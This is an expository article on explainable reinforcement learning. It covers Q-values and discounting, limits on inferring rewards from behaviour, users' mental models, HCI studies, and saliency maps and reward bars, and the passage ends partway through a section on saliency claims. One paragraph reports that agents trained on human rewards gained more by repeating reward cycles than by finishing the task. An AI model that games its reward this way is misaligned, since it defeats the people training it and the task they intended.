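# Interfaces for Understanding Reinforcement Learning Agents

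## What a reinforcement learning agent computes and what an observer sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Such agents have learned to play chess better than any human, and engineers also use them to control robots. An agent acts on a large set of numbers produced by training, not on rules that someone wrote, and those numbers do not match the ideas a person would use to explain its behaviour. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the research field that tries to make agents' decisions understandable to people, usually through an interface such as a highlighted picture, a chart, a few clips or a dialogue. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counted 238 papers squarely within XRL, only 55 of which included a user study.

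### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

At each step, an agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The policy may specify a single action or give each possible action a probability.

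Training does not aim at the largest next reward. It aims at the largest return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that relays signals for a dense cluster of users while its battery runs down. Staying earns more reward now, but leaving to recharge may earn more in total, so whether the trained drone leaves depends partly on γ.

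Many agents decide by means of Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will get if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Given a Q-value for every action, the agent can simply take the action with the highest. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, builds these estimates from experience. After each step the agent adjusts its old estimate by the rule

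Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where s and a are the state and action just past, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket holds the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. Since an agent learns nothing about actions it never tries, a common arrangement makes it pick at random some small fraction of the time.

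### Two balls

Suppose an agent can collect one of two balls, after which the run ends. It can reach the near ball on its first step, for a reward of 2, or the far ball on its third step, for a reward of 4. There are no other rewards. The near ball is worth 2 whatever the discount γ, because the first term of the sum isn't multiplied by γ. The far ball is worth 4γ². If γ is 0.9, the far ball is worth 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, so the agent goes for it. If γ is 0.5, the far ball is worth 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the agent takes the near one. The agent's choice changes when γ is about 0.71.

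An observer sees the agent move to a ball, but not the 3.24 or the 0.9. If the agent takes the near ball, a low discount is only one possible reason. An agent with a discount of 0.9 would do the same if its reward for the far ball were 2.4, since 2.4 × 0.81 is 1.94. It would also do so if the reward were 4 but it had only a 60% chance of reaching the ball, since 0.6 × 4 × 0.81 is also 1.94.

The agent may also not have finished learning. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and α is 1, so each update replaces the old value completely. The first time the agent reaches the far ball, only the last step of the route gains value, and its Q-value becomes 4. On the second visit, the middle step rises to 3.6. The first step, whose value affects which ball the agent chooses, reaches 3.24 only on the third visit. Until then, an agent that has already found the near ball will head for it whenever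 it is not exploring, so a far-sighted agent looks short-sighted.

A table can hold every Q-value in this small world, but larger worlds have too many states. Dividing six continuous measurements into ten intervals each already gives a million states. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the usual solution, the deep Q-network, in which a neural network takes in the state and calculates the Q-values. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the same gap that appears in the bracket above. This process can become unstable because the network also produces the targets it is trained to match, so engineers use a slower-changing copy to supply the targets and draw training examples at random from a store of past steps. Mnih and colleagues used such a network in 2015 to learn classic Atari video games. Other designs train a network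 to output the policy directly, often alongside an estimate of how good each state is.

A network can handle more states than a table, but its values are harder to inspect. An observer can find the cell in a table that holds 3.24, whereas a network produces the same 3.24 through a long calculation, using weights that also produce the values for every other state.

A machine abstraction is any internal quantity or representation that the agent uses to decide. Examples include Q-values and directions in a network's activations (the numbers its units output as they process a state). Q-values have a definition, but the same value can represent different outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 3.24 may stand for a reward of 4 on the third step or 3.6 on the second. A direction in the activations has no predefined meaning, so someone has to work out which human concept, if any, it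 corresponds to.

### How much behaviour gives away

Research on closely related problems mostly gives little reason to expect that an observer could recover an agent's discount just by watching it, however patiently. This research comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, and from econometrics, where the decision makers are people.

An agent may choose with some randomness, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. In the standard model, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their Q-values (with the amount of randomness set to one unit). At a discount of 0.9, the Q-values for the two balls differ by 1.24, and the agent picks the far one about 78% of the time. An observer who sees enough runs can work back from 78% to 1.24. As Rawat and Rust explain, behaviour reveals only this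 difference, not the Q-values themselves or the rewards, discount and expectations that went into them.

A second agent could have a discount of 0.5 and a reward of 12.96 for the far ball. Its Q-value for that ball would again be 3.24 and it would choose the ball 78% of the time, so an observer could not distinguish it from the first agent, however long they watched. If the far ball were moved so that each agent reached it on the fifth step, the first agent would value it at 2.62 and choose it about 65% of the time, while the second would value it at 0.81 and choose it 23% of the time. An observer who had attributed the second agent's discount and reward to the first would therefore have predicted the first agent's behavior correctly until the ball was moved.

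In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that when an agent randomises in this way, an observer who knows its exact policy, its discount factor and how the environment responds to each action still cannot determine its reward function. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy gives only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Ten numbers remain free, one per state, and any choice of them yields a reward function that fits the behaviour exactly. With one of these functions, an agent that looks no further than the next step would behave the same way. The observer can determine the reward function, up to a constant, by seeing how the agent behaves with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough.

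Rawat and Rust note that researchers commonly treat the discount as known in advance, although the data can identify it under certain restrictions on the rewards. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a reward inferred from an agent that discounts in one way can be too ambiguous to predict what an agent that discounts differently would do.

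These results assume an ideal observer with unlimited data, and a person who watches a few clips can infer less. They also suggest what an interface can add to plain watching. It can display the agent's internal quantities, which whoever runs the agent can read directly, or it can show the agent in situations chosen to distinguish between competing explanations of its behavior.

### Mental models, and the people who need them

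A mental model is a person's beliefs about how a system works, which they use to predict and explain what it does. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the term to cognitive psychology and say that people build these models through interaction, on top of what they already know and expect. They criticize researchers for using the term loosely, often as a synonym for "folk theory", and for studying people's models with methods that are hard to compare, such as interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests and drawings. Wrong models can cause harm, as in their example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a .gitignore file (a list of files for version-control software to skip) and so sends confidential data to an outside company.

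*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the earlier literature, sets a fairly demanding standard for a good mental model, which should let a person interpret the system, predict it, simulate it mentally, and know its limits. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) adopts an earlier distinction between functional models, which cover how to use a system, and structural models, which cover how it works. For the ball agent with a discount of 0.9, a functional model might be "if a ball worth 4 is placed further away, the agent will fetch it". This holds until the ball is eight steps away, where its discounted value falls to 1.91 and the agent goes to the near ball instead. A person with the structural model, that each step of delay reduces the value by a tenth, would have predicted this change.

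Explanations can support such a model at different scales. A local explanation accounts for one decision. For example, the agent went left because it valued the far ball at 3.24 and the near one at 2. A global explanation describes the whole policy, such as how far the agent will travel for a ball of a given value. Saulières sorts the literature slightly differently and finds 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions, and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. The last number is surprisingly low, since observers watch sequences. Saulières suspects it reflects the influence of research on classifiers, which make one decision at a time.

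An explanation's audience matters as much as its scale. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, finds that researchers classify users by either their expertise or their role with the system. Four kinds of user are worth distinguishing for reinforcement learning agents, and they differ in both expertise and role.

Developers must find out why an agent misbehaves and repair it. If an agent always takes the near ball, for example, a developer needs to know whether somebody set the discount to 0.5 or training stopped too early, because the two faults need different repairs. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends that explanations for developers be detailed and feed into the next round of training.

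Domain experts, such as a doctor who reviews an agent's treatment advice, know the task but not the algorithm. They must judge the agent's decisions by the standards of their own field. Such a doctor doesn't know what the symbol γ means, but might accept or reject the advice on learning that the agent counts a benefit two steps away at a quarter of its value.

A teammate working alongside the agent has to predict its next move in time to adjust, so an explanation that takes a minute to read is of little use, even if it is accurate. Lay users mostly need to know when to rely on the agent, and they are also the easiest to confuse. A chart with 3.24 next to 2 is very useful to a developer but means almost nothing to a lay user. The same 2025 survey warns that people who do not know a game may not understand why a highlighted feature matters, and suggests that narrative explanations could be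 easier for them to follow.

### Watching an agent that is still learning

People form mental models of an agent even without an interface. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied the models that observers form from behaviour alone. They were interested in people who teach robots by giving feedback. Such a teacher is a kind of teammate, but one who must also deal with a policy that keeps changing. In earlier experiments, people taught and watched at the same time, so their feedback altered the behaviour they were interpreting. Hilpert and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves as teachers but let them only watch.

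In the first study, researchers interviewed nine people, five of them students with some exposure to reinforcement learning and four with no background in it. The participants watched a Q-learning agent with a simple table learn to cross a frozen lake, a grid of tiles with holes in the ice, and said aloud what they thought was happening. In the second study, 34 people received a plain-language introduction to reinforcement learning and then completed a longer questionnaire online. They watched three clips of each of two robots, from early, middle and late in training. One robot, also a table-based Q-learner, had to clean up dirt in a room without breaking vases. The other, which used neural networks, had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. Participants answered four open questions about each clip, giving 816 responses in total, from which the researchers extracted 1,105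 separate statements. The answers in both studies fell under four themes.

| Theme | Mentions in the interviews | Kinds of inference in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | to achieve the task; to do it quickly, accurately or safely; to learn about the surroundings; no goal |
| Knowledge | 36 | of the task and its outcomes; of how to carry it out; of the surroundings; no knowledge |
| Decision making | 50 | undirected; from past experience; from expected outcomes; no decisions |
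| Learning mechanisms | 18 | exploring; feedback; reasoning; no learning |

Observers did well only at judging how much each robot had learned. Their estimates rose from clip to clip and followed the real learning curves closely enough to reflect that the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the other robot was ahead later. By the final clips, observers had also almost stopped saying that the robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings.

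Hilpert and colleagues did not score observers' statements against what the agents computed, so it is unknown how often observers were wrong about the agents' internal workings. They do report one mismatch, in which an interviewed observer inferred that the agent aimed to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward contained nothing about safety. The agent learns to avoid holes because a fall ends the run, and with it any chance of the reward for reaching the exit. An observer who thinks the agent is cautious will correctly predict that it avoids holes, but might also expect it to keep its distance from them, which gains the agent nothing where moves never slip. In the second study, participants again named safety among the goals, this time for the robot that delivered medication, even though the briefing had described the rewards. A cover story about a patient may have encouraged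 this.

Other statements fit the algorithm poorly. Some observers thought that the cleaning robot was working out a path to the dirt, or that it had divided the room into quadrants. A table-based Q-learner does neither, because it only looks up a number for each available move and has no representation of a quadrant or a vase. One interviewee came very close to an accurate description, saying that the agent was "just mapping certain actions to certain states". Explicit mentions of machine learning were rare, with eight cases in the second study.

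The evidence that people think in these four themes is weaker than it appears from the numbers. In the first study, the agent looked like an elf, and the interviewer asked what was going on in its "brain". The second study replaced the elf with robots but asked outright what goals and knowledge the robot had, which tends to prompt people to supply some. Participants also rated all four themes as relevant, but being asked about them may have prompted that answer too. One researcher did the main coding, and colleagues reviewed it. It seems safe to conclude that people readily describe a learning agent as they would a person, but they might not arrive at these four themes unprompted.

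That habit can affect the agent as well as the observer's understanding of it. Hilpert and colleagues point to experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people trained an agent by giving it rewards. The teachers used rewards to tell the agent that it was on the right track, but the algorithm treated them as a quantity to maximise. The resulting feedback contained cycles of positive reward, so an agent could gain more by repeating a cycle than by finishing the task.

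## How human-computer interaction researchers took up the problem

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems for them. HCI researchers began studying reinforcement learning agents fairly late, largely through work on how ordinary users can correct software that learns from them. Some of the ideas they now apply to agents come from experiments with a radio station and an email program.

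### A radio station that learns

At CHI, the main HCI conference, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) asked in *Tell Me More?* how much users need to know about a learning program to correct it. They built an internet radio service that chose songs by the similarity between artists. Listeners could correct it by rating songs or by telling it, for example, to avoid a whole decade. Kulesza and colleagues called the service an "intelligent agent", meaning a program whose behaviour is settled only once it has learned from its user, but the service did not use reinforcement learning.

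Sixty-two people, only one of whom reported any familiarity with computer science, used the service for five days. Everyone first had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Thirty of them had another 15 minutes on how the program worked, including how it judged two artists to be similar and where it got its descriptions of them. The researchers then tested everyone's mental models with six multiple-choice questions, in which participants chose which of four actions would best achieve a given goal. A right answer earned between 1 and 4 points, depending on how many options the participant felt able to rule out, and a wrong answer lost points on the same scale. Scores could range from −24 to +24.

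The group with the extra lesson scored significantly higher on the first day and again on the fifth. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so five days of use taught people little about how the program worked. It did make the group without the extra lesson more confident. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the other group's final rating, which had fallen from 5.6 to 5.3, even though they still understood the program less well.

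The evidence that understanding helped people correct the program is weaker. The extra lesson did not make people significantly more satisfied with their playlists. People whose scores improved most over the five days were more likely to say that correcting the program had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in those ratings. This link might instead exist because successful corrections taught people how the program worked. Kulesza and colleagues doubt this, because in the group without the extra lesson, people who made more corrections did not improve more.

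### Four principles for explanations

A human tutor gave the lessons in that experiment. Three years later, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) presented *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* at IUI, a smaller conference on intelligent user interfaces. Their prototype itself showed users the reasons for its decisions. It looked like an email program and sorted messages into folders by topic. For each message, it displayed the words and folder sizes behind its choice, and users could correct it by changing how much a word counted. Participants' understanding was 52% better than with a conventional system, and they corrected mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

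*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) lists four principles from this line of work: be iterative, be sound, be complete, and do not overwhelm the user. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers everything that matters to the system's decisions. It is iterative if people can build their understanding over many small interactions.

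For the agent that chooses between two balls, the explanation "it valued the far ball at 3.24 and the near one at 2" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the discount, rewards and distances. "It always goes for the bigger reward" is unsound, because the agent would take the near ball if the far one were eight steps away.

The principles can conflict. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of a model that uses 10,000 features. An explanation that mentions only the ten most important is easier to read but less complete. Describing a neural network as a decision tree also makes the explanation easier to follow, but less sound, because it describes a different model. Kulesza and colleagues lean towards saying more. In an earlier study, people had built the best mental models from the most complete explanations and had distrusted the least sound ones.

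They could choose a model that was easy to explain. Their email program used a simple classifier that combines word frequencies with folder sizes, so a picture of the words and a bar chart could show nearly the whole calculation. A deep Q-network's calculation cannot be shown this way, and there is more to explain because a Q-value depends on everything the agent expects to happen later. Anderson and colleagues nevertheless applied the principles to a reinforcement learning agent, in an experiment that showed 124 people saliency maps, charts of expected rewards, both, or neither.

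### What expert commentators explain

Other researchers looked for a model of good explanation in people who explain for a living. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, CHI 2018) studied professional commentators on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Although the players were human, the commentators were in a similar position to someone watching an agent, because they could see what a player did but not the reasoning behind it.

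The researchers took one game from each of ten professional matches. The games had 16 commentators in total, and the researchers sorted 1,024 of their explanations by the question or questions each one answered.

| Question answered | Explanations |
|---|---|
| What is happening in the game? | 595 |
| What could happen? | 376 |
| How should one play? | 233 |
| How good was that action? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
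| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

Dodge and colleagues were surprised to find so few "why" answers. In earlier research by Lim and Dey, about 48 of 250 participants had wanted to know why a system acted as it did. The gap is wide, though the comparison is loose because one figure counts remarks and the other counts people. Dodge and colleagues suggest that a knowledgeable audience may not need to hear why, or that commentators may not have time to say it. A commentator explaining why a player is building air defences has to connect them with the flying unit the player spotted earlier, while the game moves on. Commentators often stated a general rule instead, such as what a player needs to build when enemy units gather across the map, and left the audience to infer the reason. They may also have given few reasons because they could not be sure of them.

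Commentators almost always kept on screen a display of what each player was building. They opened the list of existing units 51 times, 30 of them when a fight was about to start, and rarely looked at figures on past performance. Dodge and colleagues conclude that an explanation interface should prioritize what an agent is doing and what it can see over its scores. This seems reasonable for a spectator or a teammate who has to keep up, but a developer can pause the recording and probably needs the reasons that the commentators left out.

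*The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, by Penney, Dodge and colleagues, later combined this study with one of game enthusiasts. Anderson and colleagues describe the two studies as covering the supply of and demand for explanations. In the demand study, experienced players tried to make sense of a StarCraft II game that they believed an AI was playing.

### Where the research appeared

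A survey and a workshop brought reinforcement learning to the attention of HCI researchers around 2020, though neither was mainly about explaining trained agents to people. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi published the survey at the 2020 conference on Designing Interactive Systems (DIS). It covered interactive reinforcement learning, in which people guide an agent's training, and offered interface researchers design principles and a list of open challenges. CHI hosted the workshop online in May 2021. Its organisers wanted a research agenda for interactive systems that take account of users' abilities and preferences, and were also interested in reinforcement learning as a way to understand human intelligence.

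People who guide an agent with feedback need to understand the agent to know whether their feedback worked. The observers in the study by Hilpert and colleagues imagined themselves in this role. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports that people tend to assume that their feedback has improved an agent, even when it has made the agent worse.

Most research on explaining reinforcement learning agents seems to have appeared outside CHI. Amir and Amir presented HIGHLIGHTS, a method for summarising an agent's behaviour, in 2018 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. At AAMAS in 2026, Fernandes and Sardinha reported in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* that explanations from an agent working alongside people brought no statistically significant gain in performance. IUI has published related work, including *Wait, But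 Why?* (Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues, 2021), on ways to explain behaviour in strategy games. In 2026, AAAI, a general AI conference, published a paper on explaining sequences of decisions.

The contribution of visualization conferences and journals is harder to estimate, although some interfaces clearly borrow from visualization research. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, describes a chart where users pick groups of an agent's runs to compare.

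CHI does not appear to have published a full paper on explaining reinforcement learning agents in 2025 or 2026, though this finding is tentative. It is less clear whether DIS or UIST, a conference on interface technology, published one. Several HCI papers from those years deal with newer kinds of AI system instead. *XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a short paper at CHI 2026, presents a tool for finding failures in teams of language-model agents, which the researchers designed after interviewing 12 practitioners. At IUI 2025, Brachman and colleagues wrote about users' mental models of an agentic chatbot, and at DIS 2026, Petridis and colleagues compared how people communicate long pieces of work to humans and to AI.

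### One term, many measurements

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), presented at IUI in March 2026, reviewed 88 empirical studies of what people believe about AI systems. Some studies evaluated whether people understood a particular system, while others collected lay theories about a whole class of systems. The usual distinction between functional and structural models did not cover everything researchers were looking for, because some studies treated people's models as analogies or as comparisons with a human being. Researchers based their choice of method more on the kind of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models. The review offers nine guidelines for choosing methods more deliberately.

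Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, who are planning a workshop for IUI 2027, say that use of the concept of mental models in AI research has grown steadily since 2018. They say results are hard to compare because the methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is. They plan to have participants pair up and elicit each other's mental models of a coding agent or an image generator, with each participant choosing the method.

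The studies already described support this complaint. Kulesza and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers and weighted them by confidence. On their scale, a person who answers four questions correctly with full confidence and two incorrectly scores 14 if the wrong answers were near-guesses, but 8 if the person was certain of them. The score mixes what people know with how well they judge their own knowledge, although the difference between the groups remained without the weighting. Anderson and colleagues asked people to describe an agent and predict its actions. Hilpert and colleagues sorted people's statements into themes without marking them right or wrong. These results cannot be converted into one another, so readers cannot use them to determine which interface produces the better mental model.

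### Five positions and where they part

Designers of interfaces for reinforcement learning agents have taken five broad positions:

- Show what the agent computes, because the quantities behind a decision are the most direct evidence of why the agent made it.
- Show selected behaviour, because people can learn a policy from examples if someone chooses the examples well.
- Describe the agent in human terms, because people reason with familiar concepts, causes and rules.
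- Teach people the agent's own concepts, because a very capable agent may have found ideas that people lack but could learn.
- Let people ask questions, because users know best what puzzles them.

An interface can combine several of these. For example, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a system that answers users' queries with clips of the agent.

Researchers disagree over whether people should learn the machine's vocabulary or have it translated into their own. Displaying Q-values or teaching an agent's concepts requires people to learn something new, and lay users may not manage it or want to. Translation into human terms spares them the effort, but a familiar word can mislead. The observer who thought that the agent on the frozen lake wanted to be safe used a word that fitted its behaviour but not its reward. Clips need no vocabulary, but viewers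 supply their own, and Hilpert and colleagues found that they readily describe an agent as they would a person.

Researchers also disagree about how much detail helps. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) favours demonstrations, citing earlier evidence that numerical rewards and costs overwhelm people when the policy or the environment is complex. Kulesza and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that an extra 15 minutes of instruction on how their radio service worked made it more mentally demanding to use. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Their instruction came before people used the service, whereas earlier work they cite found that explaining individual decisions during use increased both frustration and mental effort. A radio service is also simpler to explain than most policies.

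Researchers also disagree about what counts as understanding. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of an explanation reveal only users' opinions, and that researchers should also measure what people can do with it. The radio experiment supports this argument, since both groups ended up equally confident. Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, treat predicting an agent's behaviour and understanding it as separate aims, and found that people rated several kinds of explanation as more useful for one aim than for the other.

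Researchers who agree to measure what people can do could still disagree about which test to use, because different tests suit different positions. Asking people to predict the agent's next action suits an explanation of a single decision, while asking them to pick the agent's goal from a list suits an overview of its policy. Gyevnar and Towers also describe an experiment by Puri and colleagues, which measured how well people solved chess puzzles with explanatory help from an agent. Someone could do well on that test without being able to predict the agent's actions.

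## Showing what the agent computes: saliency maps and reward bars

Watching an agent often isn't enough to tell why it made a choice, so some designers think an interface should display the numbers behind the choice. The Q-values an agent compared when choosing are part of how it chose, whereas a description in words can be wrong about the agent.

A network produces too many numbers to show them all, so designers have to choose which to display. Most human studies have tested either saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that most affect the output, or reward bars, which break down the agent's expected future reward.

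### How to make a saliency map

One common method is to change part of the input and measure how far the output moves. Anderson and colleagues made their maps this way, for a strategy game with forts, cities and tanks:

1. Give the network the current state and record its Q-value for an action.
2. Change one property of one unit, for example by turning an enemy fort into a friendly one, and leave everything else alone.
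3. Run the network on the altered state and record the new Q-value.
4. Take the size of the difference, ignoring whether the value rose or fell. This is the unit's saliency.
5. Repeat for every unit, and colour each unit's place on the map from black (no change) through red, orange and yellow to white (a large change).

They made a separate map for each of five properties: health, size, whether a unit was a tank, whether it was a city or a fort, and whether it was a friend or an enemy. For health, they tried values 30% higher and 30% lower and kept the larger change. They scaled the maps by the highest saliencies in 16,855 games so people could compare brightness across maps.

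*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes three other methods. Two alter the picture on the screen, one by blurring a small patch and the other by painting over an object in the background colour. The third calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

The agent values the far ball at 3.24. Cutting that ball's reward from 4 to 3 lowers the Q-value to 2.43, a saliency of 0.81. Moving the ball one step further away lowers it to 2.92, a saliency of only 0.32, so the ball's brightness on the saliency map depends on which change the designer tried. The map also misses the near ball, the agent's only alternative, which stays black because removing it does not change the far ball's Q-value.

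### Splitting a Q-value by kind of reward

Reward bars deal with what the agent expects to get. An ordinary Q-value mixes everything good and bad into one number, and reward decomposition keeps the kinds of reward apart. A designer first names the kinds, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. At every step the environment then returns one reward for each kind c, and the total reward is their sum:

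R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a)

The agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind, which counts only future rewards of that kind. After each step it applies the rule

Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s,a) + α [ R_c(s,a) + γ Q_c(s′,a′) ]

This resembles the Q-learning rule, except that a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, where Q-learning uses the best available one. The algorithm that learns in this way is called SARSA. Adding up the rule over all the kinds gives the ordinary SARSA rule for the total, so

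Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. This works because every kind assumes the same next action. If each Q_c assumed whichever next action was best for its own kind, the parts could describe futures that cannot all happen, and their sum could be too high.

The parts matter when we compare the familiar agent with one in a slightly different world. In that world, picking up the near ball earns a reward of 5, but 30% of the time it also damages the agent, which adds a reward of −10. The expected reward from damage is therefore −3.

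| Agent and action | Balls | Damage | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, far ball | 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 |
| First agent, near ball | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second agent, far ball | 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 |
| Second agent, near ball | 5 | −3 | 2 |

The totals are identical, and both agents go for the far ball. Only the bars show that the second agent expects more from the near ball itself and gives it up because of the damage. If someone removed the hazard and the second agent learned that it was gone, it would switch to the near ball, since 5 is more than 3.24, while the first agent has no such reason to switch.

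A designer can also subtract one action's bars from the other's. For the second agent, choosing the far ball loses 1.76 in balls and avoids 3 in damage, a net gain of 1.24. Saulières traces this "reward difference explanation" to work by Erwig, Juozapaitis and colleagues, who also proposed a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here avoided damage is the only item on the list, because 3 is more than 1.76.

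Reward bars don't show how likely each reward or loss is, or when it would come. The −3 could stand for a 30% chance of losing 10 or a certain loss of 3. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) addresses the timing by splitting expected reward by time step. Displaying this split would distinguish a larger, later reward from a smaller, earlier one with the same Q-value.

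Someone also has to name the kinds of reward, usually before training, so a developer cannot simply add the bars to a finished agent. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model for part of this work. The model receives the code of an existing reward function and a short description of the system, and returns a version of the function split into named parts. Viewers who misunderstand these names will misread the bars.

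### Maps, bars, both or neither

The fullest test of both displays took place in autumn 2018. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) first reported it, and a longer analysis followed in 2020. None of the 124 participants at Oregon State University was a computer science major or had taken an AI course, though 97 had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games.

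The researchers built their own game to limit the number of choices. The agent controlled a tank and had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points when it or its friends were harmed. After destroying an object, it moved to a new map with its remaining health. Six neural networks, one for each kind of reward, supplied the Q-values after training on 30,000 games.

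Each participant saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither, with about 31 people in each group. After a 20-minute tutorial, everyone worked through the same 14 decisions. For each decision, they predicted the agent's target and gave a reason before seeing the agent's move and any display assigned to their group, so a display could help only with later predictions.

At the end, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions against four ideas, each worth 25%: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for finer points and subtracted a little for mistakes. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the answers and agreed 90% of the time, then one of them scored the rest.

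Only the group with both displays described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). Judging by the published variances, the gap was about 23 points out of 100. Pooling the groups gives a rough idea of each display's effect. People who saw bars, with or without maps, did significantly better than people who did not (p = 0.012). The corresponding difference for maps was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). In the groups without bars, people with a background in gaming or engineering gave better descriptions, but background made little difference in the groups with bars.

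The bars also exposed a fault in the agent. During training it sometimes moved at random, and a random move could hit a friend. SARSA includes the effect of such accidents in its Q-values, so these predicted heavy damage to friends even when the agent attacked an enemy. The predictions remained after training, although the random moves had stopped. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". Only about one in eight of the participants who saw the bars noticed it, eight people in total, and none of the other participants did.

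Participants who had seen saliency maps were more likely to mention that the agent became reckless when it was close to dying, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned it had seen maps, compared with about half of all participants.

The gains in understanding came with higher mental demand and slower decisions. Among people who saw any display, those with bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those with maps alone. The group with both displays ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At every decision, having both displays also added more time, relative to the control group, than the sum of what each display added on its own.

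The prediction results were less encouraging than the descriptions. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays predicted worst and the control group predicted best. On four others, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly without any help. On two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

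Bars helped most when an enemy tank was present. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, but many participants expected it to defend a friendly city from one. In the hardest of these cases, only 19 people predicted correctly, and 13 of them had seen bars. The bars' labels may have helped them, since none of the six kinds of reward covered damage to tanks.

Many people who had seen reward bars tried to predict the agent's move by imagining what its next bars would look like. The group that saw only bars also referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group. Some of them may have spent their limited time studying the bars instead of the map.

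People can describe an agent's general behavior correctly and still mispredict a particular decision. One participant with both displays reasoned that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). This rule generally held, and the scoring scheme gave credit for it, but this time the agent chose a different target. A control participant predicted the target correctly by picking the enemy with the lowest health.

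People with both displays could look at four rows of saliency maps, while people with maps alone had only one. Some of the overload may have come from the additional maps rather than from combining maps with bars. Anderson and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when people ask for them. Even this small game required 24 bars, six for each of four actions, and they cite an estimate of about 10²⁶ possible actions in StarCraft II. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the four-way comparison, so its results are still specific to one small agent.

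### Whether a saliency map explains anything

Anderson and colleagues studied what people learn from saliency maps, while Atrey and colleagues asked whether the conclusions researchers draw from them are true. They examined 90 papers and found that 11 used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims were explanations of an agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

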